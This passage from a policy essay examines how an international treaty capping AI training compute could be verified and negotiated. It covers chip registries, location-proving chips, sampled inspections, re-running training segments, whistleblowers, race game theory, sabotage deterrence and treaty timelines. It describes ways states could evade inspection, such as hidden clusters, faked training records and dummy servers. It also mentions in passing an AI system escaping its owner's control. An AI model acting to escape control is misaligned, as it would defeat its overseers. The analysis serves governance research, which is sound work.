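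The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes a little at a time. Training a banned model on 100,000 chips for a month is like an abrupt diversion, and training it on 10,000 chips for ten months is like a protracted one. Inspections every three months would be frequent enough to stop a cluster of up to about 32,000 chips, but a larger cluster could finish training between visits. Unlike plutonium, chips aren't used up, so a cluster that inspectors miss can start training another banned model the next day.

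### Declared and hidden chips

The most detailed study of how to check an AI treaty also starts from the IAEA's approach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have states declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have four things to establish:

- The state really did the work it declared.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
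- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large clusters that it didn't declare.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the state will use a hidden site, and the chance of catching it will be about 30%.

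IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material until the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1990s. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Even so, it often can't rule out hidden material. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others it could conclude this only about the declared material. An AI inspectorate is unlikely to do better in its first years.

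The main methods differ in what they show and in how many secrets they put at risk. The judgments of readiness below mostly follow Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory records and a chip registry | How many chips exist and who should have them | Possible with present technology | Few |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings and large electrical loads | In use for other purposes | Few |
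| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Long established at nuclear sites | Site layout and security |
| Security features in the chip | Where a chip is and what it ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Models and data, if the features fail |
| Network taps | What chips send one another | Research | Models and data, if a device leaks |
| Power meters and re-run samples | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Research | Models, data and training methods |
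| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything the staff know | Available now | Depends on the source |

### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count at the factories that make them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting these factories, where inspectors could tell from the machines what kinds of chips each one can make. If every chip had a unique identifier, a registry could record its owner and location. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

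Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a state has registered a million chips and 10,000 are missing, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Some chips will be missing because they broke, so the state should have to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them.

The United States already tries to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and its experience is discouraging. Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to data-centre operators. One operator, Megaspeed of Singapore, was among Nvidia's largest customers in the region, and American officials suspect that it passed advanced chips on to China. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025. That total includes loans and deposits,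 so it doesn't show how many chips Megaspeed bought or how many reached China. Some Nvidia chips evidently did get there. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, says two Chinese firms installed advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head.

The American investigation of Megaspeed began in May 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Federal agents first made an on-site check in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its sales records (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*). Nvidia's compliance staff also visited Megaspeed, which would not let them look inside some boxes, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that summer. In 2026 Indonesian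 police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed official said they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

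On 8 December prosecutors charged three people with diverting Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). No court has yet tested these allegations. The delay is a problem for a treaty whatever the courts decide, because thirteen months passed between the start of the inquiry and the agents' visit, and 10,000 diverted chips could have finished a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than ten months.

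The December charges expanded a case from March over an alleged scheme that eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* (2026) valued at $2.5 billion. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, that would buy about 80,000 chips. A single developer with all of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. The accused also allegedly set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the Justice Department announcement reproduced in MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A registry is therefore not much use if inspectors only count servers.

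A treaty would give inspectors more power than Nvidia's staff had. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation, so Megaspeed's closed boxes would have been enough to raise an alarm. But a government that hides chips on its own territory controls the customs officers and the police, which makes it a much more capable opponent than a smuggler.

### Chips that report their location

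A chip could help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Singapore in less than

2 × 3,800 / 200 = 38 milliseconds.

A chip that really was in Singapore could answer in a few milliseconds. The method is hard to fool because a chip can delay its answer but can't make the signal travel faster. But it depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, since otherwise another machine could answer in its place.

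In December 2025 Nvidia said it was preparing optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including the chips' location. A treaty would need a compulsory version that both sides trusted, which will be difficult to agree on. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

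Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips across a border. The Commerce Department was working in November on licence terms that would bar Chinese customers from remotely using advanced chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Soeriaatmadja cites.

### Looking from outside

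Large data centres are easy to spot by satellite. The first nuclear arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on satellites and other equipment that each state operated itself, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). States seem relatively willing to accept this kind of monitoring, which needs no foreign inspectors in their territory.

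Electricity use is a second clue. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. A load of that size is hard to hide, but 10,000 chips need only 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Inspectors also can't tell from a photograph or an electricity bill whether a data centre is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

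### Checking the work at a declared site

Inspectors who walk through a data centre can count chips but can't see what the chips are calculating. Occasional visits can also miss a violation or find it too late. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. If a state had 50 declared data centres and broke the rules at one of them, 18 visits to different sites would have a 36% chance of including that one. Even if inspectors visited the right site, the violator might have finished training months earlier. Inspectors would have to be there permanently or leave equipment behind, as the IAEA increasingly does for round-the-clock surveillance.

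The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the strictest approach. It requires continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips. Where those checks can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This rule would give states a strong reason to help make the checks work, but it could shut down a large part of the AI industry if the methods for checking weren't ready when the treaty took effect.

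Sampling makes continuous checks affordable. Suppose 2% of the jobs at a site break the rules. The chance that 150 random checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If it recognises one only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78%. If 1% of checks on lawful jobs raise a false alarm, inspectors will have one or two false alarms to investigate in every round.

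Inspectors should check random chips at random moments, so that a run using 2% of the site's computing time comes up in 2% of the checks. If they checked random jobs instead, a banned training run might be one job among 10,000, and 150 checks would find it only 1.5% of the time. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, fewer than 150 checks could be enough. At a site with 100,000 chips, a violator would need 10% of the chips to reach that cap in 290 days, and 29 checks would catch a share that large with 95% probability. A much lower cap would require more checks, because a violator could reach it quickly with a smaller share. With 2% of the site's chips, reaching the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft would take about 15 days.

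None of this applies to undeclared sites. A chip that inspectors don't know about has no chance of being in the sample.

### Proving what a chip did

To check a training run, inspectors need evidence that the developer can't easily fake. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps records of its training runs, and when an inspector retrieves a snapshot, the developer must show which declared run produced it. An undeclared run would leave snapshots that the developer couldn't match to any declared run.

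The developer might falsify the training history, so inspectors would repeat parts of the run. They would start from one saved version of the model, train it on the declared data and check whether the result matched the next saved version. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 such segments and the developer has faked 5% of them. Inspectors would have to re-run 59 segments to have a 95% chance of including a fake. On a secure cluster of 1,000 chips, each segment would take 2.9 days and all 59 about 170 days. If the developer saved the model ten times as often, each segment would take 7 hours and 59 re-runs would take 17 days. But 10,000 saved copies of a 400-billion-parameter model would fill 8 petabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training records need more than the weights.

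Repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same numbers, because chips can add the same figures in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to deceive such re-runs.

Re-running also can't reveal work that left no records. To detect that, inspectors could measure the chips' power use from outside, estimate their total computing, and compare it with the declared jobs. But if a site has a million chips and the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the work of 50,000 chips could go unnoticed, and those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with margins of error at big plants. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant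 quantities.

Network taps would monitor the computation more directly. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a tap could record this traffic for comparison with the declared job. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Both states would have to examine the taps thoroughly, because one would fear that they were spying tools and the other that their owner had rigged them.

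Security features inside the chip could reveal the most. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets an inspector and a developer combine secret information for one agreed purpose. Both sides first inspect the program that will process their data, the hardware keeps the data encrypted, and the program outputs only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". UK AISI has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

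A pilot among willing partners is a much easier test than a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the chips' current security features, and states may have to replace chips that are too insecure. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust security features that only the other's companies have checked.

### Protecting secrets

A state may want proof that its rival is complying but refuse to hand over its best model in return. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Inspectors and developers could run sensitive checks in a small data centre that both sides guard, where large amounts of information can enter but only a verdict can leave.

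Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to IAPS, they found workable approaches even under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. They were more doubtful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, because few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones. This suggests starting with large data centres, but an agreement limited to them would leave out some of the AI that worries governments most.

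The technical methods are also far from ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they think states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Companies and governments could pay for prototypes now and invite experts to break them. If they waited until a treaty was under negotiation, negotiators would have few methods they could rely on.

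### People who know

Inspectors can use whistleblowers and interviews without any new technology. A large secret training run needs engineers, managers, electricians and suppliers. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

If only 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them informs falls to 18%. Even that is too high, because it assumes that each person decides independently, while a government can choose loyal staff and threaten them all at once. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could offer informants asylum and money, and forbid states from punishing them, but it could hardly protect relatives who stayed behind.

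Intelligence agencies will watch for hidden data centres whatever the treaty says, because spying doesn't require the other state's consent. Their evidence is hard to use in public. An agency may lose its source if it explains how it learned of a site, but other governments have little reason to believe its claim without that explanation. An inspectorate with the right to visit suspected sites could help by acting on a tip and then reporting what its own inspectors saw.

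These human methods matter most for hidden sites, where sampling doesn't work and the chips may lack the best features. Their effectiveness is also the hardest to assess, so it would be unwise to give a numerical probability of finding a secret cluster.

### Scattered chips and better algorithms

A violator could spread its chips across distant sites. Training this way is slower and less convenient because the chips have to keep exchanging updates, but researchers have reduced the traffic. In 2023 Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that let eight groups of chips train a language model while communicating 500 times less than usual. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. Inspectors therefore have to look for smaller sites as well as giant buildings, although Prime Intellect's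 model took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it doesn't show that a violator could train a frontier model this way.

Spreading AI training across small sites weakens satellite and power monitoring more than other checks. If 10,000 chips were split evenly among ten sites, each site would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would attract little attention. A chip registry would still work, because the number of missing chips is the same wherever they are. More sites also mean more staff and suppliers who might reveal the training. States worried about scattered training should therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into photographing data centres.

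Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the total number of chips needed. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The significant quantity will have shrunk from 2.9 million chip-days to about 107,000:

| Chips | Time to train the model today | Time in three years |
|---|---|---|
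| 100,000 | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 107 days |

Inspectors who now have most of a year to find 10,000 hidden chips would have a week and a half. They would also have to worry about clusters of 1,000 chips, which they may be unable to find. Faster chips would leave them even less time.

Lowering the cap each year would keep the rule aimed at the same level of ability, but only until the cap reached a size that inspectors couldn't check. If they can reliably find 10,000 chips but not 1,000, and are content to catch a run that takes most of a year, they have

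log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

before a cluster they can't find is enough to do the same work in the same time.

Baker and colleagues accept that no system of checks can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the newest and largest models, so that governments can understand a dangerous capability and prepare defences before many others can reproduce it. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, but this would greatly hinder useful research. Without such limits, a cap on training would be a temporary measure, and states would have to use the two years or so to repair the systems that the next models could attack.

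## Getting rival states to join and stay in

Even a government that can inspect its rival's data centres may prefer to race. Its choice depends on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is and how much it expects to gain by building it first.

### Two beliefs about the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Each country either holds back or races, and racing means spending less effort on reducing risks. The country that finishes first gains A and the other gains B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that holds back while the other races has a smaller chance, x. If either country races, both lose c because of the extra danger.

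Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is 1. The table lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing instead of 6, and if China races, the United States gets 5 by racing instead of 3. The same is true for China, so both race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back.

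Now suppose both governments think racing is much more dangerous, so that c is 4.

| Stag hunt (c = 4) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, a country does best to hold back if the other country does the same, and to race only if the other races.

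Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 75%, a gain worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and in a stag hunt if it is above 2.

A government that regards AI as a decisive weapon and trusts its engineers to control it will see a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches that result by assuming that states care more about being ahead than about safety, because defeat by a rival seems more immediate than loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), however, argues that the greater the advantage AI could give a state, the greater the danger of pursuing it. If an AI system could overpower a nuclear state, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the system would also threaten its owner if it escaped control.

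Even a small chance of disaster can produce a stag hunt. In a simpler model from *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 10% chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. But the result depends on what heads of government believe, so a president who considers the risk negligible will still want to race.

### What inspections can change

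In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so, q, is high enough:

6q > 4q + 2(1 − q), so q > 50%.

Inspections that raise a country's confidence from 40% to 60% therefore change its decision. The required confidence is 2/c, so if c were 10, the country would need to be only 20% sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could make an agreement possible even if they were far from perfect.

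In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, because if the United States learns that China is holding back, it knows it can get 7 by racing. An agreement also needs a penalty, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the threat to resume the race can be enough. In the example above, a state that cheats gets 5 instead of 7 if its rival notices in time and resumes racing. Cheating therefore gains nothing on average if the rival has at least a 50% chance of noticing in time.

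That chance falls as a pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep up, and after about 19 months it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not a basis for planning, but they suggest that a long pause in training should also limit new chips.

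### Offers and penalties

Sharing the benefits of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the two countries agree that whoever finishes first will give 2.5 of its gain to the other. First place is then worth 7.5 and second place 4.5, so racing adds only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to a country's expected gain, which is less than the 1 it loses by racing. But the winner would have to hand over the 2.5 after becoming powerful enough to refuse. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and the reactors were never finished. Sharing benefits continuously, such as access to models and medicines, would be more convincing than promising them for the distant future.

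Access to chips is a stronger incentive because countries want them now. A seller can't take back chips it has delivered, but it can cut off rented computing power the day a customer breaks the rules. The United States, however, is moving towards closing China's remote access to advanced chips. That slows Chinese developers, but it also leaves China with less to lose by refusing an agreement.

A club of willing states can make staying out expensive. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members and helped poorer countries with their costs. Nearly every country joined. An AI club could reserve chips and markets for members, as Trager's certification scheme would. This could persuade a country that depends on imported chips, but a club without the United States or China would have little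 leverage over whichever one stayed out.

Sanctions have the same limitation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a sanction that reliably lowered a cheating state's payoff by more than 1 would remove the temptation to race against a restrained rival. But large economies can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which many American manufacturers need, and the two governments later agreed to a truce.

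### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states would respect a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening to disable any AI project that could give one state lasting dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

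The attacks would escalate. A state would start by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on the project's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a project could not easily protect itself. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

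Under one proposal, states would agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The threat of sabotage could help bring about a treaty, since a state has good reason to admit inspectors if its rivals might otherwise attack on suspicion alone.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails in several ways. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival may not know how advanced a project is, which is also the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. An attack might only delay the project, because its owner could rebuild or train elsewhere, and it might also start a war. The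 United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk, in which case their threat to attack would not be credible.

A reply posted under the essay proposes a clearer trigger, which is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Such research would probably take months to produce a decisive advantage, giving rivals time to notice and interfere. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) presents MAIM as a way to stabilise an impulse towards sabotage that states would feel anyway. The proposed trigger is better than a vague ban on "superintelligence", but rivals could easily disagree about when research had become fully automated.

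Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort under a treaty than as a substitute for one. Inspectors could establish that a state had broken an agreed limit, giving other states the clear trigger for action that critics say is missing. Without a treaty, a government would have to risk war based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers to avoid threats of preventive war altogether and rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

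### The United States and China in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk, but neither has publicly offered to limit its own AI development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Trump's statements are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma and Xi's with a stag hunt, but leaders can say such things without committing to anything, so their statements are weak evidence of what either would sign.

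China has reacted angrily to American proposals for an AI slowdown. Amodei's September essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). Chinese experts cited by the Russian state outlet Sputnik saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China (2026, *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China*). Beijing has some reason for suspicion, since a plan that withholds chips now and offers an agreement later could preserve the American lead.

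In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to promote common rules and wider access to AI. The plan would appeal to developing countries, but it does not include a cap on frontier training. The Trump administration also rejects a global approach.

China may also soon have more to bargain with. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or an app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. China could use this licensing system to restrict dangerous open-weight models if it ever agreed to do so, but the present draft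 makes open-source exports easy.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated in November that Horinger, a leading Chinese site, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months. The estimate doesn't cover either country's total computing power. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The gap in computing power greatly overstates the gap in results, since China's best open-weight models are only a few months behind in hacking ability.

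### Why a lead works both ways

A leading country may welcome a pause that preserves its lead and resist one that lets its rival catch up. The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) can be used to compare the two kinds of pause. In the paper's model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows how bad a disaster must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before each country prefers a joint pause to racing alone. It assumes that the winner takes everything. The last row extends the model to a pause that erases the lead.

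| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched countries | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, and a pause preserves it | Any level | 3.6 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, and a pause makes the odds even | 2.2 | Any level |

A freeze on all new training is close to the middle row, so the United States should like it more than China does. A cap above China's present level is closer to the last row, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. Negotiators could look for a compromise, such as a cap that lets China close part of the gap.

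A lead also gives the leader time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. If American developers secretly resumed training, they would move further ahead, and China would have no such time to respond. China might therefore demand stricter inspections in the United States than Washington would need in China.

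### Treaties are slower than AI

Past arms-control treaties usually took many years to go from proposal to force.

| Treaty | Proposal | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | India's call to halt tests, April 1954 | October 1963 | 9.5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's UN proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11.4 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British paper, August 1968 | March 1975 | 6.6 years |
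| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces | Reagan's offer, November 1981 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| START I | Reagan's proposal, May 1982 | December 1994 | 12.6 years |
| New START | US-Russian statement, April 2009 | February 2011 | 1.8 years |

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall about 1,300-fold in 6.5 years. A cap of 10^26 FLOP proposed today and in force by then would allow models as capable as those that now take more than 10^29 FLOP to train. Even if the treaty took effect as quickly as New START did, the cap would be about 7.5 times too loose. A treaty should therefore let a technical body revise the cap without requiring states to ratify the treaty again.

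New START was negotiated quickly partly because the two countries already had years of experience with START I's inspections. The United States and China have nothing similar for AI, but they could start with smaller steps. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was working within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the new AI incident channel could be as quick to set up. An informal pause can also begin quickly, though it can end just as quickly. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 with hardly any warning.

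### Objections to a treaty

Critics say that nobody could enforce a treaty against a great power, and the UN Security Council can't punish the United States or China because each has a veto. In practice, the other side would punish a violation by resuming development. It could do so without an outside enforcer, but this would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. The threat could still deter a government that values the agreement, but not one that has decided to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and in that time 100,000 H100 chips could finish three training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI treaty should therefore keep inspectors in place and training limits in force throughout the notice period.

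Another objection is that a treaty would preserve the inequality between countries with frontier models and those without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, yet all five still have their weapons. Countries without frontier models have good reason to expect similar treatment. A cap that applies to everyone is fairer than a list of permitted countries, because those behind could catch up to it, and guaranteed access to existing models would benefit them immediately. Even with that access, they would not be equal to the United States, which would still have far more chips to run those models.

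A third worry is that inspectors would become too powerful, or would spy. Reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, since the same chips can train a banned model or serve ordinary customers.

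A treaty can limit the inspectorate's power by giving it no chips or models of its own and letting it report only whether a site complies. Teams from both countries could work together, and neither could shut down a data centre alone. That would protect against a rogue inspector but also let either government block a finding against itself. The treaty should therefore require the inspectors to publish any disagreement promptly, so that the other country still has time to decide whether to resume development.
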